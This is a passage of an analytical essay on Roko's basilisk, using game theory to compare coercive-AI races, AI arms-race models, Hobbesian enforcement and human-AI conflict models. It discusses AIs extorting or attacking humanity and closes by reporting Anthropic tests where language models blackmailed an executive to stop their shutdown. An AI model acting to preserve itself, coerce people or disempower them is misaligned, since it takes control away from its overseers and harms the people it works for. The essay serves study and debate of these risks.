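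If people can't tell which of many possible agents to obey, none of those agents can expect to gain much by threatening them. Rivals therefore weaken both the AI's reason to punish and people's reason to help, under any of the decision theories. The user who had imagined the alien blackmailer thought rivals made matters worse, since somebody might then punish you whatever you did.

### The demand for one decisive argument

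Some people reject the basilisk without trying to find the mistake in the argument for it. One LessWrong commenter compared the argument to those that claim to prove God's existence by logic alone. The commenter thought the conclusion was so implausible that we should reject any decision theory that leads to it. Someone replied that plausibility is a good guide to what is worth studying but a poor test of truth, and that anyone who adopts such a decision theory needs an answer to cases like the basilisk.

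A few months after asking the question, Horosphere had not received a counterargument that seemed very powerful, and guessed that nobody knew one. Horosphere had also observed that LessWrong users agree that the basilisk will not work but disagree about why. In 2014, Yudkowsky had said that he knew of further obstacles but would not describe them, in case someone found a way round them. Unpublished objections do little to reassure anyone who wants to check the reasoning.

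*Worrying less about acausal extortion* reports that about once a month a new LessWrong user posts about this kind of worry. In the past, other users explained why there was no need to worry, and the new user often replied with a special case the explanation had not covered. A moderator told one worried user that it is often better to take a deep breath and step back than to keep trying to reason through the problem.

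No single objection has to refute Roko's argument by itself, either. For the AI to have a reason to punish people for what they did before it existed, it must follow a plan that ignores what it now knows about the past, people must have been able to tell that the plan was sincere, and enough of them must have given in and helped the right AI. If the chance of the first were 1 in 10, the second given the first 1 in 100, and the third given both 1 in 10, the chance of all three would be 1 in 10,000. Those figures are invented, and Horosphere could dispute every one of them. But someone who can't prove that any of the three is impossible may still have good reason to think that they will not all be true.

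## People who build a coercive AI because others might, 2014 to 2026

In the 2014 LessWrong thread, one participant wondered why anyone called the basilisk acausal, since a woman who buys shares in a company that builds an AI and later collects a dividend has gained by ordinary causation. Someone replied that shareholders can count on their dividends because the law enforces them, whereas an AI that already exists gains nothing by spending resources to reward people for past help.

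A simpler argument followed that did not rely on acausal trade. People choose what kind of AI to build, and could design one to reward its builders or to punish everybody who did not help. Those building the punishing kind would know that it would punish people because they were designing it to. They would build it out of fear that someone else would otherwise build one first and that they would be among those it punished. The commenter admitted having no strong reason to think that anyone was going to build such an AI.

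In the distrust argument from the first section, people build a coercive AI because others might. They act in 2030 on what they believe about one another at that time, so the objection that the AI can't influence its past does not apply to them.

Refusing threats also protects people less here than it protected Alice against Bob, because those who build a punishing AI out of fear of each other will not stop when one bystander resolves never to give in. Another participant in the thread argued similarly that refusing blackmail isn't enough when other people can defect and create the AI anyway.

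### A game of mutual fear

A blog post, *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Roko's Basilisk* (2025), compares helping with standing by, much as the first section did, but includes a reward for helpers. It imagines an AI in 2040 that searches historical records to find out who supported its creation, which involves no backward causation. Let *p* be the chance that the AI comes to exist, *c* the cost of helping, *R* the reward for helpers and *P* the punishment for everyone else. Helping is better if

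*p*(*R* + *P*) > *c*.

With no reward, this is the first section's threshold.

The formula takes *p* as given, although *p* depends on what other people decide. In a two-person example, A and B can each build the AI alone. Anyone who builds it loses 1. If it is built, it punishes anyone who abstained, and that person loses 10. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B abstains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
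| **A abstains** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −1, −1 |

If B abstains, A gets 0 by abstaining and −1 by building. If B builds, A gets −10 by abstaining and −1 by building. Each does best by doing what the other does, so this is an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. A has no reason to build unless she doubts that B will abstain.

If *q* is the chance that B builds, abstaining is worth −10*q* and building is worth −1, so building is better even when *q* is only slightly above 10 per cent.

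In a larger group, the chance that someone builds the AI can pass the threshold even if each person is very trustworthy. Suppose each of the others has a 1 per cent chance of building it, independently of the rest. With 10 others, the chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent, and A should abstain. With 11 others, it is about 10.5 per cent, and she should build it. In the group of a hundred people from the first section, there are 99 others, and the chance is 63 per cent.

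That result assumes that a single person can build the AI and that each person's chance of doing so is independent of the others'. In the first section's example, building it took at least 5 helpers. If each of the 99 others has a 1 per cent chance of helping, the chance that 5 or more do is only about 0.3 per cent, and each would need a chance of about 2.5 per cent before A had a reason to join them. The chances are not independent if the 1 per cent is really the chance that somebody discovers a method that everyone could then use. In that case, the total risk stays at 1 per cent however many people there are.

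According to the 2025 post, belief in the AI is self-reinforcing, because the more people expect it, the more of them help build it, and the more likely it becomes. Confidence that others will abstain is also self-reinforcing in the assurance game. If A and B each expect the other to abstain, both do, and neither has a reason to change.

The post also remarks that the calculation assumes people are remarkably selfish. A exposes B to a loss of 10 if she builds the AI and he does not. If she cares about B's losses as much as her own, her loss from building alone is 11 instead of 1, and she should build only if *q* is above 55 per cent. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives a reason not to rely on such concern for others. Most of the harm from a dangerous AI falls on other people, so someone can care about humanity and still take the risk.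 In its example, a person must either deploy a very large model or try to call off the project. She thinks the model has a 1 per cent chance of being the dangerous one, and she values the future of humanity a great deal, but not ten times as much as her career. If she also believes that others will deploy such systems whatever she does, calling off the project seems to achieve even less.

### A prize for the winner

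The game changes if the AI gives its builder a benefit that no one else gets. Suppose the first AI gives its builder a prize worth 3 and punishes everyone else by 10, including anyone who was building a rival. If both A and B build, each has an even chance of finishing first.

- If A builds alone, she gets 3 − 1 = 2.
- If both abstain, each gets 0.
- If both build, each expects 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 10 − 1 = −4.5.
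- If A abstains and B builds, A gets −10.

This is a true prisoner's dilemma. A does better by building whether B abstains (2 rather than 0) or builds (−4.5 rather than −10). The same is true for B, so both build and expect −4.5, although they would have got 0 if both had abstained. How likely A thinks B is to build no longer affects her choice. If *q* is the chance that he builds, building is better for her by 2 + 3.5*q*, which is positive even when *q* is 0.

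The players face a dilemma only if the prize is worth between 1 and 12. If it is worth less than 1, it does not cover the cost of building, so A would rather abstain as long as B does, and they are back in an assurance game. If it is worth more than 12, both prefer the race to mutual restraint, because they expect more than 0 from racing even with a 50% chance of punishment. Game theorists call this a deadlock, because neither player wants an agreement to stop.

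The size of the punishment does not affect whether A is tempted to build when B abstains, because nobody punishes her in that case, whether or not she builds. A harsher punishment does make the assurance game more fragile. If the punishment is 100 instead of 10, A should build once the chance that B will build is above 1 per cent.

### What trust and inspection can do

If A and B are in the assurance game, they need only convince each other that they are abstaining. An inspector whom both trust could do this by visiting their workshops every week. As long as A is more than 90 per cent sure that B is abstaining, she abstains too, and nobody has to threaten or pay her. In the prisoner's dilemma, the inspector's report that B was abstaining would not stop A from building, because she would gain 2 by doing so.

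Inspection can still help in the prisoner's dilemma if somebody acts on the report. If a court fined every builder more than 2, A would no longer gain by building while B abstained, and the game would become an assurance game. A fine above 5.5 would make abstaining better for A whatever B did. But the fine, rather than the inspection, would change the incentives, and some authority would have to be able to collect it, perhaps from people who are about to control a superintelligence.

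The distinction between an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma is central to Katzke and Futerman's case for a treaty in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They argue that the United States and China face an assurance game, which they call a "trust dilemma", over superintelligence. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their definition of the game requires reading the first payoff in each cell of their table as the column player's.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other has more than a 1 in 9 chance, or about 11 per cent, of doing the same.

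A loses 9 by wrongly trusting B and 1 by wrongly distrusting B, so A needs to be 90 per cent sure of B before trusting B. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a state loses 1 by wrongly trusting its rival and 8 by wrongly distrusting it, so it needs to be only 11 per cent sure. The argument for distrust is strongest with payoffs like A's, where helping requires little sacrifice and the punishment is severe. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification of a treaty can be far from perfect, but that conclusion would not apply if people feared a punishing AI.

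Inspectors would also have trouble knowing what to look for. In research that Katzke and Futerman cite, Coe and Vaynman found that arms control often fails because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance also reveals military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe added that treaties work best for technologies whose military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart and that are not yet integrated into the economy. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because with present methods it would need the largest data centres. They accept that this could change if developers could spread the training across many sites.

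A data centre training a punishing AI would look much like one training any other AI, because the difference would be in the AI's goals. To be sure that nobody was building a punishing AI, people would have to inspect the training itself or agree that nobody should build a superintelligence of any kind.

### How a small doubt spreads

The assurance game with two people doesn't explain why A would think that B might build. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) develop an argument they credit to Schelling and show that a tiny doubt can be enough. In their model, the leaders of two countries simultaneously decide whether to buy new weapons. Nearly all leaders would prefer that neither country did, but a few would arm regardless of what the other did, and each leader knows only their own preferences.

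In an invented version for A and B, building the AI lowers a person's payoff by between −0.1 and 9.9. Every value is equally likely, and neither person knows the other's figure. One person in a hundred has a figure below zero, meaning she would enjoy building it for its own sake, so she builds whatever happens. This gives everybody a 1 per cent chance of losing 10, an expected loss of 0.1, so anyone whose figure is below 0.1 builds as well. Now 2 in a hundred build and the expected loss is 0.2, so people whose figure is below 0.2 build too. Each step adds another person in a hundred until all of them build, although 99 in a hundred would have preferred that nobody did.

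Bank runs can work the same way. A depositor who doesn't need her money withdraws it because she thinks others may withdraw theirs, and they may be thinking the same about her.

The spread is not inevitable. If 1 person in a hundred enjoys building and everyone else would lose exactly 1 by building, the spread stops at once, because a 1 per cent risk is below the 10 per cent threshold. Baliga and Sjöström find that an arms race becomes certain only if people are unsure enough about how much others would gain or lose, so that there is always somebody a little more nervous than the last person to arm.

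They also find that talking can stop an arms race, even if nobody can enforce a promise. They explain the result with three kinds of leader. A very tough leader always arms, a normal one arms only if almost sure that the other will, and a fairly tough one prefers to do whatever the other does. Before deciding, each can claim to be a hawk or a dove. The very tough and normal leaders both say "dove", to make the other less likely to arm. The fairly tough leader says "hawk". This makes the other more likely to arm, but it removes any uncertainty about whether they will, which matters most to a leader who wants to match. The messages therefore carry information. If the leaders who always arm are rare enough, talking reduces the chance of an arms race from certainty to nearly zero.

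The economist Robert Aumann raised a common doubt about such talk in 1990, that each side's assurances are worth little because it wants the other to disarm regardless of its own plans. The doubt has less force in the first game between A and B. If A builds, she gets −1 whether or not B does, so she gains nothing by tricking him into abstaining. With the prize of 3, tricking him would raise her payoff from −4.5 to 2, so B has good reason to ignore what she tells him.

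Baliga and Sjöström give examples of both outcomes. In 1935 Britain accepted a naval agreement that limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of its own, but Hitler had no intention of keeping to it. The test ban treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1963 succeeded, perhaps because both were sincere. They add that talk is useless in a prisoner's dilemma, since everyone already knows that both sides prefer to attack.

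### Whether the present AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

Nobody has published evidence of a race to build a punishing AI. Several researchers have modelled the race to build very capable AI, and there too it matters whether trust would be enough to stop the race.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model in which several teams race to build the first AI, and each can go faster by neglecting safety. The danger can grow with the number of teams and the hostility between them. More surprisingly, it can also grow with how much the teams know about each other. Inspection could still help, depending on what it reveals. A team that learns its rival has stopped has less reason to hurry, but one that learns its rival is slightly ahead may cut corners to catch up. Inspectors should therefore ideally report whether a team is building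 an AI, but not how close it is to finishing.

The researchers who have since disagreed about the prisoner's dilemma mostly disagree about two quantities, namely what the winner gains over the loser and how bad it would be to lose control of the AI. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, put both into one inequality. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to build the AI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

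(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and in a coordination game like the first one between A and B if *c* is larger. The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival does not.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20, *x* is 0.3 and *c* is 25. The left side is 0.2 × 80 = 16, which is less than 25, so both countries would keep to the normal pace if each trusted the other. Now suppose the winner's AI punishes the loser, so *B* falls to −60. The left side becomes 0.2 × 160 = 32, which is more than 25, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. (Abraham and colleagues assume that *B* is positive, but the inequality depends only on the difference between *A* and *B*.) By this calculation, if the countries feared a coercive AI, trusting each other would no longer be enough to stop the race.

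*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the 2026 post mentioned in the first section, implies the opposite, that the loser's fate makes no difference. The post assumes that nothing happens if neither side builds the AI. A side that builds alone either wins the prize or loses control of the AI, and it can't lose to a rival that isn't racing. Abraham and colleagues assume that one of the two countries is certain to build the AI, so even if both hold back, one will eventually win and the other will lose. So whether a severe punishment for losers creates a prisoner's dilemma depends on whether mutual restraint would prevent the AI or only delay it.

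On the post's assumptions, whether building alone is worse than mutual restraint depends on the danger of losing control. Let *W* be the value of winning and *D* the size of the loss if the winner's AI escapes control. Building alone is worse if the chance of losing control is above *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*). This threshold is 50 per cent if *W* and *D* are equal, 10 per cent if the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

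A reader objected that the prize might be much larger, because getting superintelligence quickly could let an elderly leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The post's author answered that government leaders do not consider life extension in these decisions, though heads of AI companies might. The reader expected politicians to start considering it at about the same time as they start taking extinction seriously, since both follow from taking superintelligence seriously.

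In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, the answer depends on circumstances. Two states each choose to race or pause, and a state that races and wins faces a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and *C* is the harm from losing control, measured on the same scale. When the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything, the paper's formulas give these results.

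| Uncertainty about the technology | Both race | Each does what it expects the other to do | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | *C* below 1.6 | *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 | *C* above 8.9 |
| 0.2 | *C* below 0.8 | *C* from 0.8 to 2.2 | *C* above 2.2 |

The middle column shows the assurance game. The column before it, which Roussel and colleagues call "preemption", shows the prisoner's dilemma. If one state is well ahead, there may be a fourth result, "subversion", in which the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe and the weaker state races to overtake it.

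When the states are less certain what it takes to build a superintelligence, less fear of catastrophe is enough to make them pause, because a state that races is less sure of winning. As in the RAND report's model, somebody wins even if both pause, so punishing the loser makes restraint harder. The model covers only the case where the winner takes everything. Extending it so that losing is as bad as winning is good raises the lower threshold in the first row from 1.6 to 4.2.

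The model has two players who each choose once, and it treats *C* as a known fact. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that states act on their beliefs about *C*, which may differ. They think perceptions of the danger have been rising since 2023, citing polls, open letters and the creation of government AI safety institutes, but this evidence doesn't show what leaders would do with a decisive lead.

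*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a race in which players choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. An unsafe player scores 2.4 if the other is safe and 2 if the other is also unsafe. A safe player scores 1 if the other is also safe and 0.6 if not. A single round is a deadlock, since both players prefer 2 each to 1 each. But unsafe players also accumulate a risk of losing everything. Over a whole race, two safe players expect 59 each, and two unsafe players expect 68 each before allowing for the risk. Once the risk is above about 13 per cent, both would do better if both were safe. Even then, the unsafe move gives a higher score in every round, and a player may notice only that.

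Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts by assuming that the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most growth, yet both sides end up sabotaging each other. Katja Grace of AI Impacts questions inferring such payoffs from people's behaviour. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she argues that going fast is not clearly good even for someone selfish. She grants that the companies say they are racing and appear to be. But people also race in an assurance game if they expect others to, so racing doesn't show that they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

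The models reach different conclusions because they depend on figures that nobody can yet measure. They do agree that a side that is sure its rival will race usually has a reason to race too. Katzke and Futerman give an example of how this can happen even if winning brings no prize. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that China has a 20 per cent chance of building one if the United States does not. If the United States regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as losing control, it will build. It would stop if it could be persuaded that China's chance was below 10 per cent.

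### Why the AI would have to be a punishing one

In early 2026, someone answering Horosphere on LessWrong accepted that the popular version of the basilisk has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma among its builders, but thought it somewhat silly. The commenter argued that the dilemma arises only if people have already agreed that any superintelligence they build will extort people. Getting everyone to agree on any design is hard, and it should be harder when the design is so strangely menacing. People would therefore have to solve a more difficult coordination problem before they faced the problem of stopping one another from building the AI.

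This objection requires slightly more agreement than the argument needs. A single team building a punishing AI could frighten everyone else, if they thought it likely enough to succeed. But the objection is right that fear of superintelligence in general is not enough. Let *b* be the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence and *g* the chance that, if they do, it punishes bystanders and spares helpers. A has a reason to help only if *b* × *g* is above 0.1. Even if somebody is certain to build a superintelligence, *g* must still be above 0.1. She must also know which project to help, since an AI that spares its own supporters might not spare a rival's.

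The step from fearing a punishing AI to building one has another gap. Suppose A fears that B will build a punishing AI and decides to build hers first. If the first superintelligence can prevent others from being built, being first protects her, and making her AI punish B adds nothing to that protection. She could build an AI that keeps her safe and leaves everyone else alone. If other frightened people reason the same way, their projects don't threaten her or each other. In the invented version of Baliga and Sjöström's model, the share of people who build punishing AIs would then stay at the original 1 in 100.

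Baliga and Sjöström note that there is little distinction in practice between offensive and defensive weapons, so a country that arms only to defend itself still alarms its neighbours. By contrast, builders who could choose an AI's goals could make that distinction, though their neighbours might not believe them. An AI that served only one group would also worry everyone else for reasons unrelated to past conduct.

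The spread of fear is easier to explain if most people can't build their own AI. They can only contribute to an existing project on somebody else's terms. If that project has announced that its AI will punish bystanders, a frightened person who contributes makes the punishing AI more likely. The people who set the terms must want the punishment for some reason other than fear, such as to stop others from leaving all the work to them.

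The respondent in 2026 also compared a punishing AI with one that kills everybody, and thought there was a significant chance that the AIs people are on course to build would be the second kind. Such an AI would kill its builders too, so nobody wins by building it while others hold back, and a ban should be easier to agree on. The respondent still thought a ban was barely feasible, because too few people were convinced of the danger.

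The example with A and B supports the comparison. Suppose the AI is meant to spare its builders but has a chance *e* of harming them as badly as everyone else. In the game without a prize, A's expected loss from building is now 1 + 10*e*, so she should build only if the chance that B builds is above 0.1 + *e*. If *e* is 0.3, the threshold rises from 10 to 40 per cent. If *e* is 0.9 or more, she should never build, however much she distrusts him. With the prize of 3, the expected payoff from building alone is 2 − 13*e*. This is negative if *e* is above about 15 per cent, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

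The distrust argument therefore requires builders who can control their AI well enough to be nearly sure it will recognise and spare them. Anyone who thinks people don't yet know how to give a superintelligence reliable goals has reason to doubt that builders have this control. Builders who did have it could just as well build an AI that punished nobody.

Horosphere replied that a superintelligence would probably prefer to exist, whatever its builders had in mind, and that the worry was about this preference, not about people choosing to build a punishing AI. The respondent answered that this preference doesn't imply extortion. Horosphere's reply moved from the claim about the builders back to the claim about the AI, so the objections to Roko's argument apply again.

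### The builders' fear and the AI's reasons

Suppose 40 of the hundred people helped build the AI out of fear, because each thought that others would. In 2060 the AI is running and can read everything they wrote about their reasons. The AI can learn from those records why it exists, but they don't weaken the fixed-future argument against punishing the other 60.

The builders are in much the same position. In 2030, they may have wanted bystanders to expect punishment. By 2060, they have the AI and are safe from it, and some of the bystanders may be their friends or children. If the AI still took instructions, they would have little reason to tell it to punish anyone. A builder who wanted the threat to be credible in 2030 would have had to rule out changing their mind later, as Ann did with her contract. With an AI, that means making punishing bystanders one of its goals and ensuring that neither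 the AI nor its owners can later remove that goal.

People in 2030 would have to judge whether the builders had managed this. In the game without a prize, the loss of 10 holds only if the AI is sure to carry out the punishment. If A thinks the chance of that is 1 in 5, she should help only if the chance that somebody builds the AI is above 50 per cent. If she thinks the chance of punishment is below 1 in 10, she has no reason to help even if the AI is certain to exist.

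Even in a fixed future and under causal decision theory, an AI with the goal of punishment would have a reason to punish the 60, though not to get help in 2030. If the same frightened people had built an AI to protect themselves, without making punishment one of its goals, their distrust of one another would have given it no reason to harm anyone for having stayed out.

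## Coercion aimed at future conduct: from Hobbes to tests of AI systems

People who distrust one another in 2030 will probably still do so in 2060, and an AI with power over them might gain by forcing them to keep their agreements. On this reading of the distrust argument, the AI itself has a reason to coerce people. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes made the best-known argument of this kind, about governments, in *Leviathan* (1651).

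### Hobbes and the smallest penalty that works

Hobbes thought that without a government, even people who want peace have reason to attack one another first, for safety. Agreements don't help, because whoever keeps their side first can't be sure the other will follow. His remedy was a ruler strong enough to make everyone keep their agreements for fear of a punishment greater than what they expect to gain by breaking them.

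Later writers have often presented this argument as a prisoner's dilemma. The table uses the payoffs from the first section and adds a penalty *f* for anyone who breaks the agreement.

| | B keeps the agreement | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the agreement** | 10, 10 | 0, 15 − *f* |
| **A breaks it** | 15 − *f*, 0 | 1 − *f*, 1 − *f* |

If B keeps the agreement, A gets 10 by keeping it and 15 − *f* by breaking it, so A does better by keeping it only if the penalty *f* is above 5. If B breaks it, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 − *f* by breaking it, so a penalty above 1 is enough. Any penalty above 5 therefore makes keeping the agreement A's best choice whatever B does. The smallest whole number that works is 6, which leaves a player who cheats alone with 9 instead of 15. With a penalty between 1 and 5, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other.

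A ruler needs a larger penalty to deter A if she trusts B completely than if she is sure he will cheat, because she gains more by cheating an honest partner. In the first section, her gain from defecting was 1 + 4*q*, where *q* is the chance that B cooperates. The penalty has to exceed that gain, which is 5 if she trusts B completely. If the ruler catches only one cheat in four, that penalty must be above 20 instead of 5.

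The ruler needs a reason to enforce the agreement. Suppose it takes a tenth of what A and B earn, so it gets 2 a round if they both keep the agreement and 0.2 if they both break it. Then A breaks it. Punishing her would cost the ruler 3, but if it doesn't punish her, both will break the agreement in every later round, and the ruler will lose 1.8 each time. Punishing A is therefore worthwhile if at least two more rounds remain. If none remain, punishing her costs the ruler 3 and gains it nothing.

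A and B each keep 9 after the tax instead of 0.9, so they also have a reason to accept the ruler. But a penalty above 5 would make them obey just as reliably if the ruler ordered something that helped only itself. Hobbes answered that a king's wealth and strength come from those of his subjects. An AI that could produce everything it needed without people would not depend on them in this way.

One of Hobbes's laws of nature requires people taking revenge to consider the good that will follow, not how bad the offence was. They may punish only to correct the offender or to guide others. Hobbes thought hurting someone without such a purpose was contrary to reason.

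### Punishment in the laboratory

Economists have used the public goods game to test how well punishment works. Typically, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pool. Each token in the pool pays 0.4 to every player, including the one who contributed it. Each player ends up with 32 if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. A player who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything gets 44 and leaves them with 24 each. Players always lose 0.6 on each token they contribute, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma for four people.

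In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (working paper 1999, journal article 2000), Fehr and Gächter let players see what the others had contributed and then pay to reduce one another's earnings. The same people played ten rounds with this option and ten without it. Players punished free riders heavily although they gained nothing material by it, and they punished more the further a free rider fell below the group's standard. Contributions fell towards zero without punishment, but when it was available in groups that stayed together, about four in five players contributed all 20 tokens in the last round.

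A player in a stable group might punish someone to get more out of them later. To exclude this motive, Fehr and Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic punishment in humans*, had 240 students change groups after every round, so that nobody met the same person twice. Taking 3 units from someone cost the punisher 1. Over six rounds, 84 per cent of the students punished somebody at least once, and in about three quarters of cases an above-average contributor punished a below-average one. In the last round with punishment, about 39 per cent contributed everything and 78 per cent contributed at least 15 units, whereas in the last round without it, 59 per cent contributed nothing.

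These students seem to have punished partly out of anger, even though it could not benefit them, so it is a mistake to assume that every agent punishes only for gain. The experiment is not evidence of whether an AI would share this tendency. The punishment did benefit other people, because a student who lost 9 units for free riding tended to contribute more to a new group in the next round.

Contributions also rose as soon as the experimenters introduced punishment, before anyone had used it. This resembles the basilisk because people were responding to a punishment they only expected. But the players had heard the rules from the experimenters and knew roughly how other students would react to a free rider. The people of 2030 have no such knowledge of an AI that does not exist yet.

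The later effect of the punishments depended on the players still being there afterward, being able to see what the punishment was for, and having to choose again. These conditions don't hold when the AI of 2060 punishes a bystander, because no one can make the choices of 2030 again.

The AI might hope that punishing bystanders would teach everyone else to obey it from then on. This could work by showing what the AI is willing to do, as a price war builds a chain store's reputation. But it is an odd way to enforce an order. In the table above, the penalty works because A can avoid it by keeping the agreement. A person who stood by in 2030 can't avoid the penalty by obeying in 2060, so it gives her no reason to obey. An AI that wanted obedience in 2060 would do better to penalise disobedience then.

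Punishment can also fail if it falls on the wrong people. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the game with 1,120 people in 16 cities, in groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. In some cities, including Boston and Copenhagen, players mostly punished free riders. In others, including Athens and Muscat, many also punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, possibly in revenge for earlier punishment. Average contributions in the game with punishment ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18.0 in Boston.

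In the example of A and B, if cheats lose 8 but people who keep the agreement lose 4, the difference is less than the 5 A can gain by cheating an honest partner, so A still has a reason to cheat. To make people cooperate, a ruler must punish cheats by at least 5 more than everyone else. A ruler who hurts people at random gives them no reason to cooperate, however severe the punishment.

### Distrust between people and AIs

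So far the AI has been an enforcer among people who distrust each other. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), Salib and Goldstein examine distrust between people and AIs. They model humanity as one player and AIs as the other, so their result is the same even if people trust one another completely.

Under present law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. If its goals differ from the company's, the company has a reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the police and courts would take the company's side. An AI capable of strategic reasoning can foresee this and has a reason to disempower people first. People can foresee that too. In the model, each side can "attack", which means trying to permanently stop the other from pursuing its goals, or "ignore" the other. In each pair of payoffs, humanity's is listed first.

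| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore AIs** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side gets 1,000 more by attacking if the other attacks, and 2,000 more if it does not. So both attack and get 1,000 each, though they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Salib and Goldstein chose these figures to illustrate the incentives. They acknowledge that the real situation might be an assurance game, but they regard the prisoner's dilemma as plausible and the hardest case to solve.

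Hobbes's remedy works badly here. In theory, a penalty above 2,000 for attacking would end the dilemma, but no court would be left to impose it after a successful attack by the AIs. The threat of a penalty for a failed attack also adds little, because an AI that expects people to shut it down already expects about the worst they can do.

A legal right not to be shut down would give AIs something to lose, but Salib and Goldstein think it would be fragile. Suppose humans can exploit AIs without destroying them, and the AIs can either obey or attack. The AIs will obey only if they get more than the 1,000 they would get from mutual attack, and humans will exploit them only if humans keep more than 3,000. An unopposed attack on the AIs is worth 5,000 to humans, so humans could give the AIs 1,500 and keep 3,500. But if the attack were worth only 3,999, no division would satisfy both sides. The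 AIs would also doubt that humans would keep respecting a right that requires humans to give up so much.

Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing power, and a court could enforce the bargain. In their example, an honest exchange is worth 3 to each side. An unopposed attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker but ends all trade, and 1,667 exchanges would be worth slightly more.

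This total counts an exchange in the distant future as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed, but at some discount rates no number is enough. If each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking remains the better choice. Their argument therefore holds only if exchanges are very frequent or the two sides are very patient.

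They also concede that contract rights wouldn't make peace certain. The new game is an assurance game, so a side that expects an attack should still attack. Let *V* be the value of long-run trade to each side and *r* the chance that the other side attacks. Trading is better only if

*r* < (*V* − 5,000) ÷ (*V* − 4,000).

After 1,667 exchanges, *V* is 5,001, and even a 0.1 per cent chance of attack (*r*) is slightly too high. If *V* is 6,000, trade is better as long as *r* is below 50 per cent. If *V* is 15,000, the limit rises to about 91 per cent. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while AIs are still weak, because humans would then be giving up something valuable and AIs would have better reason to believe in humans' sincerity.

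### When an AI needs nothing from people

The proposal is meant for AIs roughly as powerful as humans. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would not restrain an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself and had nothing to gain from trade. Contract rights could make matters worse if an AI used its earnings to become that powerful.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, develops this into a general criticism of relying on trade. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the bargaining failed. Suppose a conflict with AIs would cost people half of what they had before AI. They would have reason to accept even a deal that left them with only slightly more than half. The agreement could be peaceful and preferable to conflict for both sides, yet people would be much worse off than if AIs had never existed.

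In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Suppose the AI's technology makes resources five times as productive for people, so that a fifth of the stock leaves them as well off as before. Suppose a fifth is also enough to maintain the workers and institutions the AI depends on. If the AI doesn't care about people at all, both sides can do better with a deal than without each other only if the AI would lose more than a fifth of its output without human help.

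Once the AI needs no help, people can keep more than a fifth only if they could do it damage worth more than a fifth of its output. Damage worth 30 per cent would be enough. But if the AI became ten times as productive, the same damage would be worth only 3 per cent of its output, and people would lose their leverage. Mohseni concludes that they would then stay as well off as before only if the AI cared enough about them.

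The conclusion depends on Mohseni's stated assumptions that, as AIs become more capable, they will need people less and the harm people can do to them will matter less. Salib and Goldstein expect trade between humans and AIs to last longer than many people think. Even an AI that is better than humans at everything has limited time and computing power, so it may gain by leaving some work, such as maintaining its data centres, to people. They make an exception for cases where an AI is short of something humans need to survive, such as energy, because the AI might then find people more trouble than they are worth. Mohseni notes that others have argued that an AI that doesn't need people also has less reason to harm them.

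*Against Coercion* (2026) asks why a superintelligence would remain loyal once it owned its own hardware. Part of its answer is that when there are several AIs, legally secure ownership would prevent any one of them from trying to dominate. This is less reassuring if one AI is much stronger than the rest.

People might also try to deter AIs. Salib and Goldstein mention an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Doing so could hurt AIs much more than people. Like Ann's contract with her neighbour, the system could deter an attack only if the AIs knew about it before they decided whether to attack.

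### Blackmail in Anthropic's tests

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes experiments in which the AI company Anthropic tested how 16 language models from several developers behave when people plan to replace them. In the best-known experiment, a model managed email for an invented company. The messages it could read showed that an executive intended to shut it down at five o'clock that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Many models wrote to him threatening to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

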